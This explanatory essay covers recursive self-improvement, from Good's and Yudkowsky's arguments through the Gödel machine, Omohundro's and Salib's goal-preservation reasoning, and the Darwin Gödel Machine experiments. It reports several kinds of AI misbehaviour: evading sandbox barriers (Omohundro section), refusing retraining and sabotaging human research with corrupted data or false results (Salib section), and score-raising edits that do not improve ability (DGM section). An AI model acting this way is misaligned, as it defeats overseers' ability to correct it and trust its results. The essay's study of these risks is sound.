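# Whether an AI that can modify its own code would do so quickly, and how limits on data and network access affect it

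## What it means for an AI to change itself, and why it was expected to be fast

An AI system that can modify its own code can do so within minutes, and some already do. Becoming much more capable this way takes longer, because most of what a modern system can do depends on parts that only expensive training can change. AI now speeds up AI research, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) tentatively estimates that the effect is probably not yet strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people, chips or data, though it seems to be getting stronger. Limits on data or network access have little effect on a program that only has to pass tests on its own machine, but a much larger effect on a system that needs outside resources such as fresh measurements, human writing or extra computers.

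Self-modification means any change an AI system makes to its own program, weights or training, whether or not the change is an improvement. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) described self-improving software as a dream of computer scientists since the field began. The idea stayed close to a thought experiment for most of that time, but language models that write working code have made it a practical matter.

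### What there is to change

At the centre of a product like a coding assistant sits a model, whose behaviour depends on its weights: numbers, often billions of them, that training sets. Around the model runs an agent program, the ordinary software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. (Engineers also call this a scaffold or a harness.)

The agent program is the easiest part to change. Suppose a coding assistant keeps failing to find files in a large project. Without changing the model itself, it can write a small search script and add a line to its own instruction file so that it uses the script next time.

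Changing the weights takes training. A firm with a customer-service chatbot might collect the replies that solved customers' problems and train the model further on those, so that the chatbot's own output changes its weights.

An AI can also work on its successor, a new model that replaces it. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next (*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, Los Angeles Times). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went further and argued that each version of Claude could soon build the next with no human involved (*Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, Axios, 2026).

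These changes take very different amounts of time. The agent program is text, so a model can open the file, rewrite a function, run it and restore the old file if the new one breaks, all in a few minutes. Researchers can locate and alter some narrow facts or habits in a model's weights, but nobody can improve its reasoning by reading through the numbers and editing them by hand. Training improves it indirectly, by running the model on many examples and shifting the numbers slightly after each batch in whatever direction would have given better answers. A small adjustment might take hours on a few chips, while a new frontier model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, after a long series of trial runs.

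### Good's argument and the seed AI

The expectation that an AI would improve itself quickly is much older than today's AI systems. The classic argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966, often dated to 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and that people would never need to invent anything else.

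In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reconstructs the argument step by step. A machine more intelligent than humans will be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that humans can design. If humans designed the first machine, then that machine can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each later machine, and the chain continues as long as each one actually does what it is capable of. Chalmers sets aside possible obstacles, which he calls "defeaters", such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban.

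None of this establishes how fast an AI would improve itself. Good's passage gives no rate, and Chalmers treated the "speed explosion" as a logically separate argument, which he traced to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. The shortest version comes from a 1996 essay by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later stopped endorsing its estimate. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and AIs become the designers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the next six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so after four years there have been infinitely many doublings. Chalmers noted that physics rules out the infinity, but he thought speed and intelligence might still go far beyond the human range in a fairly short time.

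Yudkowsky's more lasting idea was the "seed AI", which he defined in a 2007 chapter as "an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement" (quoted in Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). He contrasted it with human culture, which has grown faster and faster while the brains that produce it have hardly changed. A seed AI would use its gains to improve the system that produced them, so improvements could compound.

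He had other reasons for expecting speed. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a chip can execute billions of steps in sequence, and programs do not get bored. An AI project with a good result to show might attract enough money to buy hundreds of times more hardware. The AI could use it, whereas a person cannot add to their brain. An AI would also have access to its own source code, and its designers might give it something like a sense organ for code, which human programmers lack. Solomonoff had added another reason, that copying would rapidly increase the number of artificial researchers. The argument from machine speed has lasted, and Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute and strongly opposes the whole enterprise, repeated it to the Associated Press in September 2026.

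Yudkowsky also described how self-improvement could stall. An optimising compiler, which makes other programs run faster, has a fixed set of tricks and stops once it has applied them. In the early stages, human programmers would do nearly all the improving. He pictured a ladder on which the AI, at each rung, may or may not find enough improvements to reach the next. He said he had no idea where open-ended progress would begin or how fast it would then go.

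The intuition behind the seed AI persists. "AI is code, and AI can code," the AI entrepreneur Richard Socher said in Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026). That is true of the agent program and of training code, the software that produces or adjusts a model's weights, but much less true of the weights themselves. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that could trace a line from its source code to its own thinking. A language model's weights are a very long list of numbers, which are much harder for the model to connect to its thinking.

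### The premise about difficulty

All of these arguments depend on the assumption that each improvement makes the next one at least as easy. Chalmers stated a version of this as the "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

In the doubling example, the pace depends on *r*, the time one doubling takes divided by the time the previous doubling took. With *r* = ½, any number of doublings takes less than four years in total. With *r* = 1, every doubling takes two years, which is ordinary exponential growth. This is less dramatic than it sounds, since a thousandfold gain would take twenty years, as Thorstad (2022) points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. With *r* above 1, the process slows down, even though every step is still a self-improvement.

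Thorstad, a philosopher, expects the steps of self-improvement to get harder. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the easy ones are caught first and each new catch takes longer. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving at the old rate only because the industry put in vastly more labour and capital. Thorstad thinks replacing human researchers with AIs would not help much, because the problems get harder whoever works on them. He also expects bottlenecks. If nine tenths of a process became instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, the whole process would be only ten times faster.

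The semiconductor case can support either side, though. Progress there held steady because research effort grew, and an AI that improves itself would add to that effort. Thorstad's evidence makes it likely that problems get harder, but progress slows only if difficulty grows faster than research capacity, and that could go differently for AI than for drugs or crops. Cunningham and colleagues turn this into a condition that can in principle be checked against data. They agree that Good's "unquestionably" goes too far, because diminishing returns or a bottleneck in the loop may prevent an explosion.

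### Why "recursive self-improvement" has no agreed meaning

This process is called recursive self-improvement, often shortened to RSI. Yudkowsky popularised the phrase and may have coined it. Broadly, it means that each improved version helps to make the next, though people disagree about what else it requires.

Two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, have sorted the ways people use the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI). Some people, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, use it whenever a model's abilities feed back into improving models. The researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic use it to mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Clark has also used the term more loosely, and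 Cunningham quotes him distinguishing that "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies speeds up and the speedup compounds.

So people can look at the same company and disagree about whether RSI has started. In 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described the productivity gains that scientists were reporting from AI as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he conceded that this differs from an AI updating its own code autonomously (Fortune, 2025). Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) suggested that RSI may already be happening, with humans still in the loop. A month later Favaro and Clark, using the strict sense of the term, wrote that "we are not there yet".

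The different senses of the term don't always occur together. Engineers have long used computers to design computers, so feedback alone is not new. A company could automate all its research and still see progress slow down if good ideas became scarce quickly enough. Progress could also accelerate while many people were still doing the research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore avoid the term and ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning AI progress that speeds up through AI's own contribution, with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.

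### The loop

The procedure is much the same whatever part of itself a system changes. The system proposes a change, tests the changed version, either keeps the change or goes back to the old version, and then starts again from the version it kept. The coding assistant might test a change to its search script by giving the old and new versions the same twenty tasks and counting the successes. A system changing its training code might train a small model both ways and compare the results.

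Proposing is usually the cheap part. A model can write a plausible edit in seconds, so the pace depends mostly on the test. Testing is also where a lot can go wrong. A change that got lucky on twenty tasks is hard to tell from one that helps, and if the test measures the wrong thing, the loop will go on selecting for the wrong thing. To keep going, the loop needs:

- a proposer that is capable enough for some of its changes to help, and the computing power to run it;
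- a checker, which is any procedure that tells the system whether a change or an answer is good, such as a test suite, a benchmark or a proof checker;
- experiment compute, the computing power that goes into trying changes out;
- data, both to train on and to test with.

Human labour may also belong on the list. Cunningham and colleagues mention that AI agents might lack the "taste" for some parts of research, in which case people become the bottleneck. Experiments also take up much of the computing power at AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You, of the research group Epoch AI, that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Researchers disagree about data. Some expect a shortage of good data to hold models back, while others argue that most algorithmic progress makes existing data go further, so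 the shortage need never hold them back. The disagreement matters for any system in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits which files, machines and networks a program can reach.

A reported gain means little without knowing which of these inputs the system had, and how many of them came from people. Five questions make one case comparable with another:

- What could the system change?
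- How did it test a change?
- How much did it gain, and in what time?
- What data, network access and computing power did it have?
- What stopped it? (A system that ran out of ideas and one whose operators ran out of money can leave the same flat curve.)

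## When an AI would choose to change itself: the Gödel machine and the argument from goals

An AI that can rewrite its own code needs some way to decide which changes to make, and it could decide to make none. The Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a machine that changes itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Researchers have also asked whether an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to improve itself, even if nobody had built it to do so.

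### How the Gödel machine works

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can contain statements about itself.

The machine runs for *T* time steps and has a goal in the form of a utility function, a formula that assigns a number to each situation it might be in. In the standard version, utility at time *t* is the total reward the machine can still expect:

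*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t*+1) + … + *r*(*T*)]

Here *r*(*t*) is the reward at step *t*, and E is the average over possible futures, weighted by probability. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a robot earns reward as long as it survives, and it has to find petrol to keep going. The expected reward takes computing time into account, so a long search for improvements is worthwhile only if it gains more reward than it loses.

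The initial software has two parts that run side by side. A problem solver deals with the outside world, and it can be any ordinary learning program, even a poor one. A proof searcher looks for rewrites. It works from a list of axioms, statements that it may take as true, which cover:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the computer's memory;
- the initial software, including the proof searcher itself;
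- whatever the designers know about the surroundings, which may be no more than a range of probabilities;
- the utility function and the cost of each computation;
- the ordinary rules of arithmetic and probability.

A program can contain a full description of itself. Programmers can write programs that print their own source code, for example, and Schmidhuber relies on the same possibility.

The search then goes as follows:

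1. The searcher runs a small program that writes out a candidate rewrite and, line by line, a proof about it. Each line must be an axiom, follow from earlier lines by a rule of logic, or record something that the machine has just read from its own memory.
2. The machine checks whether the latest line is the statement it needs, which is that switching to the rewrite at a certain moment gives higher utility than continuing with the current software.
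3. If it is, and that moment has not yet passed, the machine hands control to the rewrite, which can replace all of the software, proof searcher included.
4. Otherwise the search goes on.

Some of the resulting changes would be modest, such as giving the problem solver more computing time and the searcher less. Others could be drastic. A machine with a hundred years to run might prove that it should spend ten of them building faster hardware. A machine that earns reward by repeating one simple action as fast as possible might raise its utility by deleting its proof searcher, which it no longer needs, even though this would make it less capable.

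### In what sense a rewrite is optimal

Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite the machine carries out is "globally optimal", even though the machine takes the first rewrite that passes. A procedure like that can easily settle for a small gain and miss a larger one. The machine avoids this because it compares switching now with continuing to run its current software, which includes continuing to search. The utility of continuing therefore already takes account of any better rewrite the searcher might find later. If waiting were worth more, the machine could not prove that switching now is worth more, provided its axioms do not contradict one another.

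A rewrite is optimal only relative to the utility function, axioms and search procedure that the machine started with. Much better programs may exist that the search would never find. A false axiom about the environment could also lead to a valid proof in favour of a harmful rewrite.

### Why the machine would be slow or idle

The searcher divides its time among an enormous number of proof-writing programs, and a program's share shrinks quickly with its length. If there are *K* possible instructions, a program of *n* instructions gets roughly one part in *Kⁿ*. With ten possible instructions, a twenty-instruction program gets roughly one part in 10²⁰. Even if that program needed only a microsecond to write its proof, the search would take about three million years.

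Schmidhuber's searcher is still as fast as possible by a measure computer scientists often use, which ignores constant factors, however large. The machine can also speed up its own searcher, but it has to use the original, slow searcher to find the proof for that speedup. Schmidhuber ended by asking which useful theorems designers should supply at the start so that the machine doesn't have to prove them from scratch.

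The Gödel machine has to ignore some useful rewrites because no proof of their usefulness exists. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the statement that a rewrite is useful can be one of them. The machine also misses improvements whose proofs would need more time or memory than it has. Researchers can construct environments and utility functions for which it never finds an acceptable rewrite and runs its original problem solver forever.

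This did not worry Schmidhuber, because he thought humans could not do much without a proof either. But engineers routinely adopt unproven changes that did better in trials, and accept that they will sometimes be wrong. Later self-modifying agents, such as the coding agents in Wang, Piękos and colleagues' *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, also rely on tests instead of proofs.

Schmidhuber's machine is therefore a theoretical case, with no measured gain to compare with other systems, but it shows how much a closed environment might matter. A machine with no network connection could prove that a subroutine can be made to run twice as fast, because that depends only on the code and the hardware. It would need facts about the weather, in its axioms or its inputs, to prove that one method of forecasting the weather beats another.

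### The trouble with trusting a successor

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a further difficulty they called the Löbian obstacle. It concerns an agent that acts only after proving that an action is safe. The agent considers replacing itself with a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same proof system. Approving the successor ought to be easy, since it will be just as careful.

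The agent can prove that its successor will take only actions that the proof system certifies as safe. To conclude that those actions are safe, it also needs the statement "if this system proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe". But a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that such a system can prove "if this system proves *P*, then *P* is true" only when it can already prove *P*. The agent would therefore have to work out every action of its successor in advance and prove each one safe, which would leave little point in having a smarter successor.

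The agent could instead give its successor a weaker proof system that its own can prove reliable. But the successor would have to give its own successor an even weaker system, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

The same difficulty affects the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, which the machine itself cannot prove. A rewrite that only adds speed might avoid the problem if the machine can show that the new version will do everything the old one would have done, with time left over. A rewrite that leads to new decisions is harder to justify.

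The obstacle comes from the demand for certainty. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski (2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Demski sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would keep their properties from one version to the next. Schmidhuber also thought a probabilistic version of his machine might be the most realistic, because physical hardware makes errors.

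A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, conceded in a document on Open Philanthropy's website that practical advanced AI will almost certainly not be logic-based. He used logic because it offers a clean way to study how a system should reason when it cannot work everything out. A language model that edits its own agent program does so without first proving anything, so Löb's theorem does not prevent it from making changes.

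But if an AI changes itself without proof, small risks add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite has a 99% chance of preserving some important property, and the chances are independent, the property has only about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred rewrites.

### The argument from goals

The Gödel machine looks for improvements because its designer gave it a proof searcher. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that systems with goals would tend to seek improvement even if no one designed them to. He calls this tendency a "drive", meaning that it will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it.

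His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the same subject, is a chess-playing robot. If the robot makes its algorithms more efficient once, it plays better in every later game. The same reasoning applies to a system that proves theorems or runs a factory.

A bad change would last just as long as a good one. Suppose a rewrite made the robot slightly better at planning but also made it prefer draughts to chess. By its current goal, the robot would then waste the rest of its existence, so it has a reason to reject the rewrite. Omohundro therefore expected such systems to deliberate carefully before modifying themselves, to study their own workings, and to state their goals explicitly as a utility function. The Gödel machine has a built-in safeguard of this kind. It can replace its utility function only if the replacement is better according to the old one, so it cannot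 simply adopt a function that gives huge rewards for nothing.

Omohundro allowed three exceptions. A utility function might refer to its own stored value, in which case changing that value could be the best way to satisfy the function. A very large utility function might take up memory that the system could put to better use. In the third exception, which he credited to Carl Shulman, an agent's present goals might give it a reason to adopt a real desire for revenge, even if acting on that desire would leave the agent worse off. Rivals who could see the desire would be less likely to attack.

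The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized these ideas in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His "instrumental convergence thesis" holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because those are useful for almost any purpose. These include becoming smarter and keeping their final goals unchanged. The view still has defenders. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that "if AIs can improve themselves, they probably will," but warns that people might not like the changes.

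Omohundro also doubted that restrictions would help. He argued that an AI locked out of its own machine code would treat the barrier as a problem to solve. It might build a second program to do the computations it could not do itself, or add a new layer of software on top of the code it could not access. This is plausible for the very capable systems he had in mind, but we can conclude little from it about a weaker system in a well-built sandbox, which may have the same reason to get around the barrier but no way to do so.

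The argument assumes an agent with stable goals that acts on them consistently. Omohundro defended this assumption by pointing out that an inconsistent agent can waste its resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could spend all their money travelling in circles. This gives an agent a reason to become consistent, but it doesn't show that a trained model will start out consistent or become so by itself. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examined possible weaknesses of the theory from four directions, one of which was "the messy case of human motivations". People have conflicting goals, and some work hard to change what they want.

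### Salib's reply

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks that if an AI cannot make sure its improved version will share its goals, then its desire to keep those goals gives it a reason not to improve itself. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) applies the standard case against building machines smarter than people to an AI that is considering building a machine smarter than itself. Salib uses words like "fear" metaphorically, and his argument requires only that AI systems act as if they had such states.

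His main example is an AI that makes paper clips and wants to train a better AI. It could give the new system a copy of its own training objective, the formula that awards credit during training. But if each system gets credit only for the clips it makes itself, the new, more capable system will compete with the old one for the same metal.

Salib then supposes that both systems share a single objective, so that they earn credit together. The problem remains, because a system can learn to pursue something other than its training objective, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The first AI may have learned to value bending metal, because bending earned it credit. The second may discover that casting clips is faster and learn to value that instead. The second AI would then do better on the shared objective while failing at the first AI's actual goal.

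Salib cites an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open locked chests with keys in a virtual world. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key earned more reward. The researchers then put the AI in a world with twice as many keys as chests, and it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. It had learned to value keys at least as much as the chests that earned the reward.

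An AI that retrained itself would face the same risk as one that built a separate successor. It would have to read its goals in its weights to make sure that training did not change them. Salib told critics in an online discussion that the AI could not count on noticing a change afterwards and reversing it, because the changed version would want to keep its new goals.

Salib argues that whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger in doing so, and making an improved version share its goals. He expects it to recognise the danger first. An AI that knows it has goals and understands what it would mean to be more capable already knows most of what it needs to see the risk. To improve itself, it would also need to do machine-learning research beyond the state of the art. He expects the ability to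 make an improved version share its goals to come last, because there seem to be far more ways to build a capable system than to build one that is capable and has the right goals. GPT-4, the leading model when he wrote, fitted this order, since it could explain the danger but did not seem very good at machine-learning research.

He therefore predicts that AI progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs have any influence over it. In an interview with the legal-affairs site Lawfare, he said more cautiously that the danger from recursive self-improvement would be "somewhat lower" than in the standard story.

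### How well the reply holds up

Many changes don't affect an AI's goals. A coding assistant that writes itself a better search tool keeps the same weights, as does a model moved to faster chips. Salib considers two changes of this kind, copying and faster hardware. An AI could make millions of copies of itself, but he argues that they might become rivals if each values only its own output, and that large groups often behave in ways no member intended. He grants that faster hardware is fairly low-risk. But he thinks getting it could involve something as conspicuous as building a chip factory, and that a mind running much faster might develop new priorities.

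The factory is not much of an obstacle, since a program could rent existing chips or use its own more efficiently. Salib's argument is much stronger for training, which can shift a model's goals and is also how a model gains most of its abilities. An AI that followed his reasoning might keep improving its tools and speed but refuse to be retrained.

An AI could have good reason to improve itself even at serious risk to its goals. Suppose it would achieve an amount *V₀* of what it values if it stayed as it is, *V₁* if it improved and kept its goals, and nothing if its goals changed. If the chance of keeping its goals is *p*, improving is the better choice whenever *p* × *V₁* is greater than *V₀*. An improvement that tripled what it achieved would be worth the risk if *p* were above one in three, but one that added only 10% would require a *p* above about 91%. The required chance is higher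 if a changed successor would work against the old goals, which is the case that worries Salib. He has identified a real drawback of self-improvement, but nobody has estimated how large it would be.

Competition makes restraint harder, because an AI that holds back may lose to one that does not. If only some AIs care about preserving their goals, the others will improve first. Salib replies that AIs might cooperate better than people do. They could show one another their code, an AI could predict what an exact copy of itself would do, and at first there might be only a few of them to coordinate. He also suggests that the situation may resemble a stag hunt, a game in which holding back is the best choice for each player as long as all the others hold back too. But showing code helps only if the other side can understand it, which Salib concedes may be difficult. An AI that cannot understand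 its own weights well enough to trust a successor will probably not understand a rival's weights much better.

An AI also faces competition from its own developer. If the company is going to replace the model next year anyway, the model cannot protect its goals by refusing to help build its successor. It may serve those goals better by taking part and influencing the successor.

Salib accepts that an AI that could reliably pass on its goals would have no reason to delay improving itself, but he finds this less alarming than it sounds. An AI would probably gain this ability before it improved itself in other ways only if passing on goals were easier than making AI more capable. People can already make AI more capable, so they would presumably solve the goal problem soon as well. That follows if the same solution works for both people and AIs, but an AI with a simple, explicit goal could copy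 it exactly, while people would still have the much harder task of writing down what they value. Salib replies that today's training methods don't produce simple, explicit goals. The *If Anyone Builds It* page raises the possibility that a capable AI might get around this by designing a successor whose workings are easier to understand.

The largest gap in the argument is that it doesn't cover systems that improve themselves because someone told them to. Salib deliberately leaves out tool-like AIs that have no model of their own goals, although he considers their use in AI research a serious danger. When a company runs the loop of proposals and tests on a model's agent program, the company has already decided that the system should change, so the model never has to make that decision. Salib also acknowledges that people might push AI past human ability without self-improving AI.

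His argument would matter again if a system working under such instructions also had its own goals to protect. He suggests that AIs with a reason to prevent improvement could sabotage human research by corrupting data, adding bugs or producing false results that lead to dead ends. A company whose models did this would see its progress slow and might conclude that the research had become harder.

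## An agent that rewrites its own program: the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own program. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) borrowed Schmidhuber's idea of a program that can edit itself, but they tested whether changes helped instead of requiring proof. Even a change to a coding agent that looks obviously useful, such as adding a new testing tool, can cause the model using it to make mistakes.

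### How the loop works

The first agent was deliberately simple. It consisted of Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools. One ran commands in a terminal. The other displayed and edited files, but only whole ones, so the model had to rewrite an entire file to change a single line. The tools, the instructions and the order of work were all Python code, which the agent could edit.

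Each round begins with the choice of a parent, the agent that will produce the next version. The system keeps an archive of working agents and draws the parent from it at random, with weights that favour a high score and few offspring. If *α* is the share of test tasks that an agent solved and *n* is its number of working offspring, its weight is

*w* = *s* / (1 + *n*), where *s* = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (*α* − 0.5)))

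An agent that solves half its tasks and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5, while one that solves a fifth gets about 0.05. But the stronger agent's weight also falls to 0.05 once it has nine working offspring. The search therefore keeps going back to weaker agents in case one of them leads to a better one.

A second model, OpenAI's o1, then looks for an improvement by reading the parent's source code and the record of a task the parent failed, including the hidden tests for that task. The researchers instructed o1 to pick one improvement that would help with any software project and to describe it in the kind of ticket programmers file to request a feature. The parent receives this ticket as an ordinary programming job and changes its own code to complete it.

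Because o1 could see the hidden tests, the system could have copied answers into its code. Zhang and colleagues read through the logs and edits and found no sign of this.

The new agent then attempts tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug reports from open-source projects that checks each fix with hidden tests. Testing is expensive, so it happens in stages. Every new agent gets ten tasks, and one that can still edit code gets fifty more. An agent that solves over 40% of these sixty tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive gets another 140. All 200 tasks come from three Python projects.

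Finally, the new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Of the new agents, 51.3% could still edit code. The agents could not change the archive or the rule for choosing parents, both of which the researchers wrote.

### One edit, from ticket to test

One of the most productive edits in the SWE-bench run changed the file tool. An earlier edit had let the parent agent display selected lines of a file, but it still had to overwrite the whole file to change anything. In its ticket, o1 proposed replacing the overwriting command with one that swaps an exact piece of text for another.

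The parent deleted the old command and wrote a new one called `str_replace`, which takes the old text and the new text and changes the file only if the old text occurs exactly once. The command returns an error if the old text is missing, or if it occurs more than once, because it would be unclear which occurrence to replace. The parent also wrote tests for the new command, covering cases such as repeated text and a file that does not exist.

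The resulting agent, number 24 in the archive, solved 40.5% of its tasks, and many later agents descended from it. Agent 6, an earlier attempt at the same goal, solved only 23.3%. It kept the overwriting command and added options for editing by line number or by piece of text, along with a check that blocked any edit that changed too much of the file. Zhang and colleagues use the pair to show how much depends on the way an agent implements an idea. But agent 24 also had the line viewer and agent 6 did not, so the difference in their scores may not come from implementation alone.

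The best agent at the end of the run had accumulated six edits, all fairly ordinary engineering. Two were the changes to the file tool. A third made the agent try again if its answer was empty or changed only test files. A fourth summarised the conversation when it grew too long for the model to read. A fifth made the agent produce up to three solutions, test them and choose the best, and a sixth showed the model its earlier attempts before it tried again.

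### Gains and cost

Over 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. OpenHands, the best open-source agent whose result the benchmark's organisers had checked, scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks with the same model. The best closed-source agents did better.

The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing one agent on sixty tasks cost about $350, so testing the 41 or so agents that reached that stage would have cost around $14,000. Most of the money therefore seems to have been spent on testing changes rather than writing them.

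The researchers also ran the system on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages. OpenAI's cheaper o3-mini attempted the exercises, while Claude did the rewriting. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the fifty exercises that guided the search, but from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. A gap like this is expected when a search picks the highest of many noisy scores, because the top score is usually due partly to luck. The gain on the full benchmark is still large, and the final agent did far better than Aider, a popular coding agent that people had developed and tested on Polyglot for over a year.

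Some of the improvement came from using more computing power on each task. The better agents generally cost more to run than the first one. An agent that writes three solutions, for example, uses more of the model's time than an agent that writes one. In a side experiment, the system also found edits that raised its score without improving its ability.

### How much the self-rewriting contributed

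To find out which parts of the design mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran the system with one part changed at a time.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot (search tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any edits | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent does all the rewriting | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

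The version in which the first agent does all the rewriting is the most informative one for recursive self-improvement. It still produces better agents, but those agents never write the next edit. It reached 39.0%, a gain of 19 points compared with the full system's 30. So most of the progress came from an unchanging agent doing ordinary engineering on a program with plenty of room for improvement. Letting the improved agents do the rewriting seems to have added the other 11 points.

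Even those 11 points are uncertain, because the restricted version cost about $10,000 to run, less than half as much as the full system. The share of new agents that could still edit code is better evidence for the recursive part. It was 51.3% in the full system and 32.5% when the first agent did all the rewriting. The improved agents broke their own program less often, which means they had become better at self-modification.

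The archive mattered even more. Without it, the system gained three points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot, because a bad edit stayed in the program and the damaged agent then had to write the next edit. In the full run, two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

### Transfer to other models and languages

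The edits also helped when the researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with other models and tested the finished program again without any further search. With o3-mini, the original program scored 23.0% on SWE-bench and the finished one scored 33.0%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, the score rose from 19.0% to 59.5%.

The program from the Polyglot run transferred much less well. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.0% to 33.3% on Polyglot and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%. Gains this small hardly support the claim that the improvements generalise, though Zhang and colleagues count them as evidence for it. The edits may mostly have compensated for weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models did not share.

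Results across benchmarks were also uneven. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. The researchers also ran a search on Python exercises alone, and the resulting agent did about as well in other programming languages as an agent from a search on all of them.

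### The ceiling set by a frozen model

Claude's weights did not change during the run. The system improved the agent program, which affects how much of the model's ability goes into solving the task, but it could not give the model an ability it lacked.

For example, the edit that produces several solutions helps only if the model has some chance of solving the task. If that chance is 30% on each attempt, three independent attempts raise it to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, provided there is a reliable way to recognise a correct solution. Better tools can also raise the chance on a single attempt by removing obstacles, but the gains shrink as fewer obstacles remain.

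The frozen model also limits the quality of the edits, since the system uses o1 to come up with them and Claude to write them. Zhang and colleagues accept that the underlying model limits the system, and suggest that future versions could also change the model by rewriting their own training code. They did not try this because of the computing power and complexity involved.

When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the older model, it did no better in the original program, but in the improved program it beat the older model's best score by 9.5 points. Self-modification had made the program good enough to benefit from a better model, but Anthropic had to supply that model.

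The agents ran in a sandbox, with a strict time limit on every run. They had no internet access through their terminal, though they could install common software packages from a mirror. The system still improved. Its code and test tasks were already in the sandbox, and it could call the models through their makers' online services.

### The systems before and after it

Agents had rewritten their own code before the Darwin Gödel Machine. In 2023, Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), which used a language model to improve a program whose job was to improve other programs. The self-rewriting helped with a stronger model but not with a weaker one, so such a system may need a fairly capable model to improve at all.

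SICA, the agent in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), came out shortly before the Darwin Gödel Machine. A single agent both solves tasks and edits its entire Python codebase, with no separate program for making improvements. The "parent is always the best agent so far" version in the table above is Zhang and colleagues' re-creation of this approach. It scored 39.7%, which suggests that always building on the best agent so far can leave a search stuck, although the re-creation may not perform as the original would.

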